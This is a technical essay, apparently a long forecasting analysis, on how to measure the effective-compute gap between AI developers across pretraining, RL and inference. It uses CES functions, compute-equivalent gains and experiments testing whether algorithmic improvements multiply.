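The leader's largest raw advantage is in RL, but under most of these exponents it is worth less than the fourfold advantage in pretraining. The inference estimates are better supported than the RL estimates because they come from several families of models. Both RL estimates start from OpenAI's graphs, and the higher one reflects a judgement about how misleading those graphs are.

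### Why the exponent changes with the task

All the estimates in the table come from mathematics, science or programming, where RL and longer reasoning help most. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning models were little better at writing fiction, for example, or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Because RL makes so little difference on these tasks, a tenfold advantage in RL compute is unlikely to help much.

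Epoch suggests that such tasks are harder to score automatically, or depend on how well a model interprets images. Neither explanation reliably predicts an exponent, since reasoning models did better on at least one visual benchmark and on a test of open-ended creative answers. An analyst therefore has to measure the exponent on tasks similar to those where the gap matters.

The exponent also depends on the model. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. He thinks this is because the smaller model is capable of doing the easier tasks.

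Exponents often appear to fall near the top of a benchmark. Suppose that tenfold more pretraining takes ordinary models from 50 to 60 per cent, while tenfold more RL takes reasoning models from 90 to 92 per cent. Dividing 2 points by 10 gives an exponent of 0.2. But a model at 90 per cent has few mistakes left to correct, so tenfold more pretraining might add only 4 points there, which would make the exponent 0.5. Measuring both slopes over the same range of scores avoids this error. Even this method fails very close to 100 per cent, because a one-point error in the RL gain would move the exponent from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75.

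An exponent can also fall because a stage really has stopped helping. In every half-year of model releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Past that point, the exponent for inference is zero, even if a model with more training would score higher. Gains from RL can level off too.

The opposite problem occurs when pretraining does little for a task. Suppose tenfold more RL adds 5 points to a score. If tenfold more pretraining adds 10 points, the exponent is 0.5. If it adds only 1 point, the exponent is 5, and tenfold more RL is equivalent to 100,000 times more pretraining. RL is equally useful in both cases, and the equivalent is larger in the second only because pretraining adds less. If more pretraining adds nothing, calculating the exponent requires dividing by zero.

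CEGs are distorted in the same way. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the effect of training a model further on scientific text and got a CEG of 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH, a harder set of problems. They considered some of their fitted values implausibly high. On Aqua, another mathematics benchmark, the larger of two ordinary models scored lower than the smaller one. This made step-by-step reasoning appear to have a CEG of 0.05, which would mean it was harmful, although it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points.

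Some tasks have no pretraining equivalent. A language model that can only produce text cannot run a laboratory robot, however much pretraining it has, so Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many of the systems that let models use tools and act over many steps. Even when the calculation gives a finite number, the equivalent model may be impossible to build. Epoch notes that there is not enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

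For these tasks, the comparison needs a different reference unit. If the follower could match the leader by doing more RL, the gap can be expressed as a multiple of its RL compute. If it would have to use more compute at every stage, the gap can be expressed as a multiple of its total compute.

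## Choosing whether to add, multiply or take the scarcest input

An exchange exponent converts one stage ratio at a time into a pretraining ratio. To combine the results, an analyst has to know whether compute in one stage replaces compute in another, makes it more productive, or is wasted without it. Each case has its own formula, and economists use a more general formula that includes all three.

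### Three rules and where each works best

P, R and I now stand for the amounts of compute a developer uses for pretraining, for RL and for inference per task. Y is the resulting capability, expressed as effective compute. The constants a, b and c would have to come from experiments, and they mean something different in each rule.

The weighted sum is

Y = aP + bR + cI

A weighted sum lets each stage replace any other at a fixed rate. If a is 1 and b is 2, one FLOP of RL counts as much as two FLOP of pretraining, however much of either the developer has used. The legal thresholds use a weighted sum in which a and b are 1 and c is 0. The rule works best when two stages do much the same job, for example when a developer could teach a model the same worked solutions in either of two training stages. It also works when a stage is missing. A base model that has had no RL can still answer many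 questions, and a weighted sum gives it a positive Y. The other two rules give it zero, so they can only describe models that have some compute in every stage.

The product of powers is

Y = P^a × R^b × I^c

When the stages multiply, increasing one stage's compute by a given factor always multiplies Y by the same amount. If the RL exponent b is 0.3, ten times more RL compute doubles Y, whatever the size of the pretraining run. If a is 1, Y is in units of pretraining compute, and b and c are the exchange exponents for RL and inference. An analyst who raises each ratio to its exponent and multiplies the results is using this rule. It works best when a benchmark score rises linearly with the logarithm of each stage's compute, and each slope doesn't depend on compute in the other stages. The points gained from each stage then add up, so the underlying factors multiply.

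The minimum is

Y = the smallest of P/a, R/b and I/c

Under the scarcest-input rule, the constants set the proportions in which the stages are needed. The stage in shortest supply relative to those proportions limits the result. RL on very hard problems comes close to this case. The training algorithm learns from attempts that earn a reward, so if the base model never solves a problem, more attempts at it don't help until pretraining improves the model.

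### A single formula with an adjustable bottleneck

Economists ask the same question about how easily a firm can replace workers with machines. They measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of machines, and a firm cuts its ratio of workers to machines by 2 per cent to keep its costs down, the elasticity is 2. If the firm cannot change the ratio because every machine needs exactly one operator, the elasticity is 0.

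A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is a formula in which σ is the same for every mix of inputs. For the three stages it is

Y = (uP^ρ + vR^ρ + wI^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights u, v and w add up to 1, and ρ (rho) is at most 1 and sets the elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, the economist Ted Bergstrom (2015) credits a 1961 paper by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow with first exploring these functions. They proved that a function with the same constant elasticity between every pair of inputs either has this form, possibly rescaled, or is a product of powers of the inputs.

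The formula also approaches the product as ρ approaches 0, with the weights as exponents. The last column of the table gives the effect of multiplying one of two equally important stages by ten while leaving the other unchanged.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | What the formula becomes | Factor by which Y rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Weighted sum | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | Product of powers | 3.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | A partial bottleneck | 1.8 |
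| Minus infinity | 0 | Minimum | 1 |

"Equally important" means that a 1 per cent increase in either stage would raise Y by the same amount. If an analyst measures each stage in multiples of the follower's own compute, a stage's weight is its share of the gain in Y when all stages increase by the same small percentage. Dividing each exchange exponent by the sum of the exponents gives these shares. For example, exponents of 1 for pretraining, 0.3 for RL and 0.5 for inference add up to 1.8, so the weights are 0.56, 0.17 and 0.28. An analyst can't calculate ρ from the exponents, because they describe a small increase from one starting point and ρ depends on how the shares change as the mix changes.

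Economists have a reason to multiply inputs when they model whole economies. *The CES Production Functions*, a teaching note from the Minneapolis Fed, points out that real wages in the United States have risen by a factor of ten or twenty, while the rental price of capital and workers' and capital owners' shares of income have stayed roughly constant. Only the product predicts constant shares when relative prices change that much. AI analysts have no comparable record for the three stages, because large-scale RL for reasoning dates only from 2024 and a FLOP costs roughly the same in every stage, so relative prices have hardly moved.

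### How a lead can exceed every stage ratio

Under the weighted sum and the minimum, doubling every stage doubles Y, so the smallest and largest stage ratios set limits on the gap. The leader has between 4 and 10 times the follower's compute in every stage, so its Y is between 4 and 10 times the follower's. The same reasoning covers every CES function in the table, including the product, as long as its powers add up to 1. As Bergstrom notes, these functions are all kinds of average, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it.

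Where the gap falls within the range depends on the follower's mix of compute. Adding up training FLOP gave 4.5 because pretraining makes up ten-elevenths of the follower's total, so the result is close to the pretraining ratio of 4. Taking the scarcest input gives 4, the smallest ratio, if the follower's stages are in the right proportions, but it can give a larger ratio if they aren't. Suppose the follower has enough pretraining and inference compute to support three times as much RL as it has. RL then limits the follower, and because the leader has ten times as much RL compute and enough of everything else to use it, the gap is 10.

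A product of powers can be larger than all three ratios. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower in every stage, and the exponents are 1, 0.3 and 0.5. Pretraining contributes a factor of 10, RL a factor of 10^0.3 (about 2), and inference a factor of 10^0.5 (about 3.2), so the product is 10^1.8, or about 63. Yet the follower could match the leader by using ten times as much compute in each stage.

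Both numbers are correct, but they measure the gap in different units. The follower needs 63 times as much pretraining compute if it changes nothing else, because the extra pretraining has to make up for the RL and inference compute it lacks. If it scales up its whole budget in proportion, it needs 10 times as much. The powers add up to 1.8, so multiplying every stage by t multiplies Y by t^1.8. An analyst can convert a gap in pretraining compute into a gap in whole budgets by dividing its number of orders of magnitude by 1.8. The figure of 63 is therefore not evidence that AI development has increasing returns to scale.

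The two units also give the same lead in time, provided the growth rate is in the same unit as the gap. Suppose the industry increases its compute fivefold a year in every stage. A tenfold whole-budget gap takes 1.4 years to close. In pretraining units, the same gap is 63-fold and the industry grows 5^1.8, or about 18-fold, a year, so the gap also takes 1.4 years to close. Combining the 63-fold gap with the fivefold growth rate would give 2.6 years, which is 1.8 times too long.

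With the other rules, no single power converts one unit into the other. The next table compares two developers with two equally important stages, pretraining and RL. One has twice the other's pretraining compute and eight times its RL compute.

| Rule | Gap in whole budgets | Gap in pretraining alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 9 |
| Product of powers | 4 | 16 |
| CES with σ of 0.75 | 3.7 | 39 |
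| Minimum | 2 | No amount is enough |

The stages become harder to substitute for one another further down the table. The gap in whole budgets shrinks because the leader's large advantage in RL helps less without a matching advantage in pretraining. The gap in pretraining alone grows because pretraining becomes a worse replacement for the RL compute the follower lacks. Claims that bottlenecks make a lead smaller or larger are therefore meaningless unless the unit is specified. Only the gap in whole budgets is guaranteed to lie between the smallest and largest stage ratios. Even the weighted sum gives a gap of 9 in pretraining alone, which is above both ratios.

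The better unit depends on what the follower can do. A follower planning its next generation of models will probably scale up every stage, so the whole-budget figure is closer to the compute it will need. The pretraining figure is useful for comparing a lead with older estimates of AI progress, most of which date from when nearly all training compute went to pretraining.

### What orthogonality requires

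Multiplying CEGs is valid when the improvements are orthogonal, but two improvements can be useful and work well together without being orthogonal.

Suppose a developer raises its RL compute from R₀ to R₁. The CEG of that change is the factor m for which

Y(m × P, R₀, I) = Y(P, R₁, I)

Instead of increasing its RL, the developer could have used m times as much pretraining compute. RL is orthogonal to the other stages if m is the same for every value of P and I. The same definition applies to an increase in inference or to a new method.

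Multiplication follows in two steps. Suppose more RL has a CEG of 3, more inference has a CEG of 2, and a developer increases both. Replacing the extra RL with 3 times the pretraining would give the same performance. Replacing the extra inference as well would take another doubling of pretraining, for a total of 2 × 3 = 6 times the original. The second step applies the inference CEG to a model with 3 times the pretraining and less RL. If researchers measured that CEG on a different model, the step is justified only if the CEG has not changed.

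Orthogonality allows diminishing returns within a stage. Going from 1 unit of RL to 10 might have a CEG of 5, and going from 10 to 100 a CEG of only 1.2. The two stages are still orthogonal if these figures are the same for weak and strong base models. A product of powers also requires every tenfold increase within a stage to have the same CEG.

Under this definition, the rules can be tested by measuring how the CEG of a fixed increase in RL compute changes as pretraining compute grows. Under a weighted sum, the CEG falls. For example, if a FLOP counts equally in both stages, raising RL from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds 9×10^25 FLOP, which is a CEG of 1.9 for a developer with 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 1.09 for one with 10^27. Under a product of powers, the CEG stays the same. If the stages are partial bottlenecks for each other, it rises, because a better base model can make more use of the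 extra RL.

### Why adding up loss terms does not mean adding up compute

Scaling researchers often call a law "additive", but the word can refer to any of the rules. Adding FLOP gives the weighted sum, and adding orders of magnitude gives the product. Adding terms in a formula for the loss gives a third result, between the product and the minimum.

The scaling law that Ho and colleagues start from adds a model-size term and a data term. If both terms have the same exponent, a, the removable part of the loss is

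L − E = A/N^a + B/D^a

Raising both sides to the power −1/a gives

(L − E)^(−1/a) = (A × N^(−a) + B × D^(−a))^(−1/a)

The left-hand side rises as the loss falls, so it can serve as a measure of capability. The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, a CES function with ρ = −a, so its elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 + a), or about 0.75 when a = 0.34. If the two terms have different exponents, α and β, the elasticity varies with the mix of inputs but stays between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). Both bounds are below 1, so each input is a partial bottleneck for the other.

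If each term accounts for half of the removable loss, unlimited data would remove only the data term and so halve the removable loss. With an exponent of 0.34 on both terms, the developer could get the same result by increasing both inputs by a factor of about 7.7. Under a product of powers, the gain from more data would have no such limit, and under a minimum, more data alone would not help.

At an elasticity of 0.75, the bottleneck is mild when the inputs are close to balance. Ten times more of one input is worth about as much as 2.5 times more of both, compared with 3.2 times if the inputs are multiplied. A thousand times more of one input is worth 5.9 times more of both, compared with 32 times. If the true elasticity is 0.75, an analyst who multiplies will therefore make a small error, measured as a multiple of the whole compute budget, for developers with similar mixes of compute, and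 a large one for developers with very different mixes.

The same algebra applies if the terms stand for stages of compute. Suppose a model's removable error is the sum of a pretraining term and an RL term, equal in size and each with an exponent of 0.34. Multiplying RL compute by 10 then reduces error as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10. For a model with the same initial RL compute but half as much pretraining, the same RL increase matches a pretraining increase of about 5 times. For one with twice as much pretraining, it matches an increase of about 30 times, and for one with more than about six times as much, no amount of extra pretraining could match it. A CEG measured on one of these models would therefore be badly wrong for the others.

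Experiments would have to show whether AI models behave this way. Researchers have fitted a law that adds an inference term to the loss, but a law can fit well for reasons unrelated to its form. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a scaling law may summarise observations without fully explaining their causes.

### How the choice of inputs can change the answer

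The most direct attempt to estimate such an elasticity is for AI research, where the inputs are compute and researchers' labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits a CES function to AI companies' use of the two. Compute has become far cheaper relative to wages, and if companies respond by spending a smaller share of their budgets on wages, compute must be a good substitute for labour.

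The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58 when compute is measured as total research compute, which means that one can easily replace the other. The estimate falls to −0.10 when compute is instead measured as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the margin of error easily includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its method, including the assumption that all labour is equally good.

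The two versions differ because the largest models keep growing. If a company has ten times more research compute but its largest model takes ten times more compute to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. The right elasticity depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

A similar problem arises with the stages of AI development. For example, an analyst can measure RL in FLOP or in attempts. If one developer has ten times another's RL compute but a model twice the size, it can generate only five times as many attempts of the same length. The two measures could give different elasticities, and a fit based on FLOP would mix the effect of more attempts with the effect of a larger model.

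### Who multiplies

Most published accounting of AI progress multiplies physical compute by the efficiency of the methods that use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes multiplying the gains from individual improvements as the conventional view, and cites Ho and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues as examples. On that view, if one algorithm doubles training efficiency and another triples it, using both makes training six times as efficient.

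*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an early paper on image recognition, shows how researchers arrive at such factors. It estimates how much performance improves with more compute and how much it improves each year, then calculates how long better algorithms take to deliver the same gain as a doubling of compute. They take about nine months, so algorithms multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, on top of any growth in physical compute.

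That paper's estimate of algorithmic progress includes better software for running networks on chips. An analyst who estimates physical compute from the speed chips actually reach has already counted some of this gain, so multiplying the two figures would count that part twice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* popularized this style of accounting. It adds the orders of magnitude gained from physical compute to those gained from more efficient algorithms, but discusses many of the gains from techniques such as RL and longer reasoning separately, as "unhobbling". Its total is therefore not a precedent for multiplying the three stage ratios.

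The essay from Redwood Research comes closer to treating the different kinds of compute as interchangeable. It estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation on the scale of human ability in a field. As part of its evidence, it notes that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. It also notes that o3 did about one standard deviation better than o1 on programming and mathematics contests, with ten times more compute.

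Most of the extra compute behind o3 went to RL. Taken at face value, the two comparisons imply that an order of magnitude of RL is worth 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of general effective compute, whereas Ord's exponent implies a third of one. However, RL helps more on the contests than on general exams, and o3 may also have had better methods and data. The essay also gives its rate very wide error bars. Even so, the example shows how easily a count of orders of magnitude can mix reference units.

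*GATE* reports that major AI laboratories have adopted effective compute in their strategic planning. It also points out that effective compute does not distinguish new methods that extend what the best models can do from those, such as distillation, that only reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities. This limitation matters when measuring a gap between developers, because the second kind of method could help a follower catch up while adding little to a leader's progress.

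AI companies have also used multiples of effective compute in their safety policies. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic used elapsed time as a substitute for converting the post-training improvements into compute and multiplying them in.

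An earlier version of the policy included a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. To set the margin, the company would have needed to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do, which is harder than calculating the multiple.

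Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger, which appears only in the record of past changes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or has an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. These conditions depend on dates and on judgements about capability and risk.

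Anthropic still multiplies compute and algorithmic gains in a footnote explaining what it means by a doubling in the rate of AI progress, one of the signs that AI may be dramatically speeding up its own development. If a normal year brings 3 times more compute and 3 times more efficient algorithms, the "effective scaleup" is 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of roughly 81 times. The footnote is only an illustration, and the threshold itself refers to progress in overall capabilities.

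OpenAI's policy also centres on capabilities. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks specific areas in which models could cause severe harm, such as biological and chemical weapons. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds set in law. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached the most serious risk levels, so version 2 may not be final.

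## Testing whether the gains from stacked improvements multiply

Analysts often multiply separately measured gains, but few have compared the product with the gain from a system that uses all the improvements. In their survey of techniques that developers apply after pretraining, Davidson and colleagues found the largest compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) in systems that combined several techniques, but they had reasons to doubt each of those figures.

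### InstructGPT and Minerva

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human-written examples of instructions followed well. It then used RL, scoring each answer with a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Davidson and colleagues measured each step by how often human judges preferred the resulting answers. Fine-tuning helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and RL then helped more than making it another 130 times larger. Every GPT-3 model was trained on the same amount of text, so these size ratios are also compute ratios. Multiplying them gives a CEG of more than 3,900.

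Nobody has trained the ordinary model that this figure refers to. The smallest InstructGPT in the comparison had 1.3 billion weights, so its ordinary equivalent would have about 5 trillion, almost 30 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The product therefore assumes that fine-tuning is still worth a factor of 30 for the largest model, which OpenAI couldn't check because it had no larger model to compare with.

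The test also favoured InstructGPT, because the RL step trained it to produce answers that people rate highly. On many other language benchmarks it did little or no better than GPT-3. On the three where it improved most, the version with 1.3 billion weights beat the GPT-3 model with 175 billion, which implies a CEG above 130. That figure is more reliable than 3,900 because it comes from comparing two real models, not from multiplying separate gains. Davidson and colleagues also found that a better prompt alone gave a gain of more than 130 times. Multiplying 3,900 by that gain would have given more than 500,000.

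Google made Minerva by training its PaLM model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. It then added majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. The table shows Davidson and colleagues' CEG estimates. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting | Factor from voting |
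|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 710 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Voting is unlikely to be 600 times more valuable on one set of mathematics problems than on another. The difference comes mostly from the conversion into compute, which assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Suppose that two techniques add 15 points each. If tenfold more pretraining adds 30 points, the first technique has a CEG of about 3 and the pair has a CEG of 10. If tenfold more pretraining adds only 5 points, the first has a CEG of 1,000 and the pair has a CEG of a million. If it actually adds 7.5 points, the pair's CEG is 10,000, so an error of 2.5 points in the slope changes the result a hundredfold.

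The slope for PaLM came from models whose training compute varied by a factor of only 67. Reaching a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.2 million requires extending the line at least four orders of magnitude beyond the largest of those models. Davidson and colleagues suspect the true relationship is not a straight line. They add that researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well and extra pretraining does badly, which inflates the highest figures.

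AlphaCode provides a more modest combined figure. DeepMind added six improvements, one after another, to a model with about 1 billion weights that generated 1,000 candidate programs per problem. The share of problems solved went from 6.7 per cent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2. A model with about 300 million weights and all six improvements solved 7.5 per cent, more than the larger model without them, so the combined CEG was above 6. Spread evenly, a factor of 6 is only about 1.35 per improvement. Three of the steps lowered the score, but we can't tell from this sequence whether those improvements were useless or just worked badly with the earlier ones.

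None of these cases properly tests whether the gains multiply, because a proper test requires the gain from each technique alone and the gain from all of them together. Davidson and colleagues found few studies that reported both. They suspected that techniques aimed at the same task have strongly diminishing returns, partly because multiplying the CEGs quickly produces absurd totals.

### Discounting the product

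In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the combined gain without such data. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model becomes as people invent new techniques for it. They sorted the techniques into five categories and reduced each CEG to a rough value for an average task.

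Within a category, they gave each new technique a "composability", an exponent that is 1 if its gain multiplies in full and 0 if it adds nothing. For example, they assigned a CEG of 26 to showing a model a few solved problems, and 3 to asking it to reason step by step. They judged that the two overlap and set the second technique's composability at 0.5, so the total for prompting is 26 × 3^0.5, or 45.

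To combine the categories, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest. They left the largest unchanged, raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on.

| Category | Total CEG | Exponent | Factor after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data for fine-tuning | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among several answers | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding (software that runs a model over many steps) | 44 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
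| Tools, such as web search | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The discounted factors multiply to about 45,000, compared with about 860 million for the plain product of the five totals. On a logarithmic scale, the discount removes almost half of the predicted gain.

The 0.6 is a judgement that Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. They argue for a low value because few papers combine many techniques, and because published CEGs come from tasks that suit each technique. Combining techniques can also take too much compute. Voting over 64 answers takes 64 times as much inference compute, and one of the scaffolding methods takes at least 80 times as much, so using both could take more than 5,000 times as much. Because some techniques use extra inference compute, several of the CEGs partly measure that compute, and an analyst who multiplied them by the leader's inference ratio would count it twice.

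The result depends heavily on the constant. With 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same five totals give about 1,200, and with 0.8 they give about 2.4 million. Lifland and colleagues consider both constants defensible.

Another weakness of the formula, which no choice of constant would fix, is that it discounts gains by rank whether or not the techniques overlap. The result therefore depends on how an analyst groups the techniques. For example, techniques with a combined CEG of 100 count as 100 in a single category, but as 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40, when split into two categories worth 10 each.

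The data category also seems to contain a mistake. Adding a technique assigned a composability of 0 raises the category's total from 30 to 134, when it should have stayed at 30. Correcting this would reduce the final estimate from 45,000 to about 19,000.

Even the discounted total may be too high. Lifland and colleagues point out that no set of techniques could realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits the CEG on that task to less than 10,000. The limit could differ for an average task and a newer base model, but there probably is one, and multiplying CEGs does not account for it.

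The gains from two scaffolding methods, ReAct and LATS, did roughly multiply. ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches, while LATS explores many possible sequences of steps and learns from the failures. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, Lifland and colleagues estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct and 400 for LATS. They estimated about 1,850 for the two together, slightly above the product of 1,600, although they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

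The evidence that the gains multiply is weaker than the large numbers make it seem. ReAct added 9 benchmark points, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49, one more than the sum. The gains appear close to additive in points on this benchmark, but a change of one or two points would have erased or reversed the surplus. Converting the points into compute relies on a line through only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

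Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Lifland and colleagues found four papers that tested GPT-4 without added techniques on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reported scores of 67, 80, 82 and 87 per cent. Another paper reported 81 per cent for GPT-4 with one scaffolding method and 85 per cent after adding a second. The baseline scores differ by up to 20 points, far more than the 4-point gain from the second method, so an experiment has to hold everything except the techniques fixed.

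### A controlled test on small models

Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran such an experiment for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version of the model could reach.

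Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing token order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Applying normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, before each layer's main computation instead of after it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

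Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x, which is about two thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale.

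The two-thirds figure overstates how well multiplication predicted the measured gain, because both 21.7 and 7.9 include the change from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, a factor of about 6 that the researchers measured as a single step. The experiment tested multiplication only for the changes made after that. For those changes, the measured gain of 1.33 is less than a quarter of the predicted 3.55 on a logarithmic scale.

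The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however, because it depends on how the gain is measured. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues also compared individual training runs and got a gain of 2.7, which is still below the prediction but much closer to it (78 per cent on a logarithmic scale). This second comparison may be fairer, because the gains for single components also came from individual runs.

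The researchers' explanation is that the components of a modern system suit each other. They compare it to putting the engine of an old Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine might perform far worse than it did in the Model T, and a tester would then overestimate how much progress in engines had contributed. Similarly, one old component may hurt performance more in a modern Transformer than it did in an old one.

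The invented figures below show how this misleads. A and B are two changes, and the second column gives the compute a model needs to reach some target.

| Model | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 135 |
| A only | 150 |
| B only | 180 |
| Both changes | 100 |

The true combined gain is 135 ÷ 100, or 1.35. Taking A out of the finished model raises the compute needed from 100 to 180, which suggests a gain of 1.8. Taking out B suggests a gain of 1.5. The product, 2.7, is twice the true gain. Adding each change separately to the old model makes it worse, with gains of 0.9 for A and 0.75 for B. Their product is 0.675, half the true gain. With two changes, one product always overstates the true gain by the same factor as the other understates it, because the two products multiplied together equal the square of the true gain.

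If two changes fix the same weakness, the errors are reversed. Removing one does little harm because the other compensates, so the product of the removal gains is too low. Adding either one to the old model helps a lot, so the product of the addition gains is too high. Most CEGs for post-training techniques come from adding a technique to a plainer model, and Davidson and Lifland were worried about overlap. Gundlach and colleagues removed components, and they attribute their result to incompatibility. Both products come out too high, for opposite reasons. To tell which way a product errs, an analyst needs to know how the researchers measured the gains, not just that the gains don't multiply.

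### Gains that grow with scale

The measured gain of 7.9-fold was far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for progress in language-model algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9 by published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested, and reached only about 76-fold. They suspected that some improvements save more compute at larger scales, which a test on tiny models would miss.

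To check this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and fitted a power law to each. Both curves have the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's advantage increases with scale.

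The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. According to the fitted exponents, lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 100 times as much with an LSTM. Switching from one to the other therefore has no single CEG, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG as a function of compute.

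By contrast, the researchers treat the four smaller changes as equally valuable at every scale, because the Retro Transformer's exponent of 0.089 is close to 0.093. But even this small difference would roughly double the gain between 10^15 FLOP and the 1.3×10^22 FLOP they take as typical of 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found that changing how developers divide training compute between model size and data also produces a gain that depends on scale. An influential 2020 recipe put most additional compute into larger models, while its 2022 replacement increases size and data equally. The two perform similarly at the small scales where researchers devised the first one, but the newer one does better at larger scales. Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352 from the switch to Transformers, 3.7 from the new recipe and 2.6 from scale-independent improvements. The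 product is about 3,360, which is lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

This affects the comparison between the leader and the follower even when they use the same methods. Suppose that both trained LSTMs, that the leader always had four times as much pretraining compute, and that both switched to Transformers on the same day. The fitted exponents imply that the leader's removable loss was 9 per cent lower than the follower's before the switch and 12 per cent lower after it. The Transformer widened the performance gap although both developers adopted it, because the leader, with more compute, gained more from it.

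The size of the effective-compute gap now depends on the reference method. The gap is 4 with the Transformer as the reference and 4^(0.093/0.067), or nearly 7, with the LSTM, because an LSTM needs a larger increase in compute for the same improvement. The follower would train a Transformer to catch up, so 4 is the better estimate of what it needs. As with reference units, any growth rate used to convert the gap into time should be based on the same reference method as the gap.

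The choice of baseline can change growth rates even more than gaps. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their weights to process each token. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year. But they are always twice as efficient as Transformers that use all their weights, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

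The large multipliers are much less certain than the pattern. The biggest Transformer in the experiments used roughly 2×10^17 FLOP, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate to about 65,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The researchers also found little published work on training LSTMs at scale, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the difference between the exponents. The Transformer would still have outperformed the LSTM at the sizes they tested.

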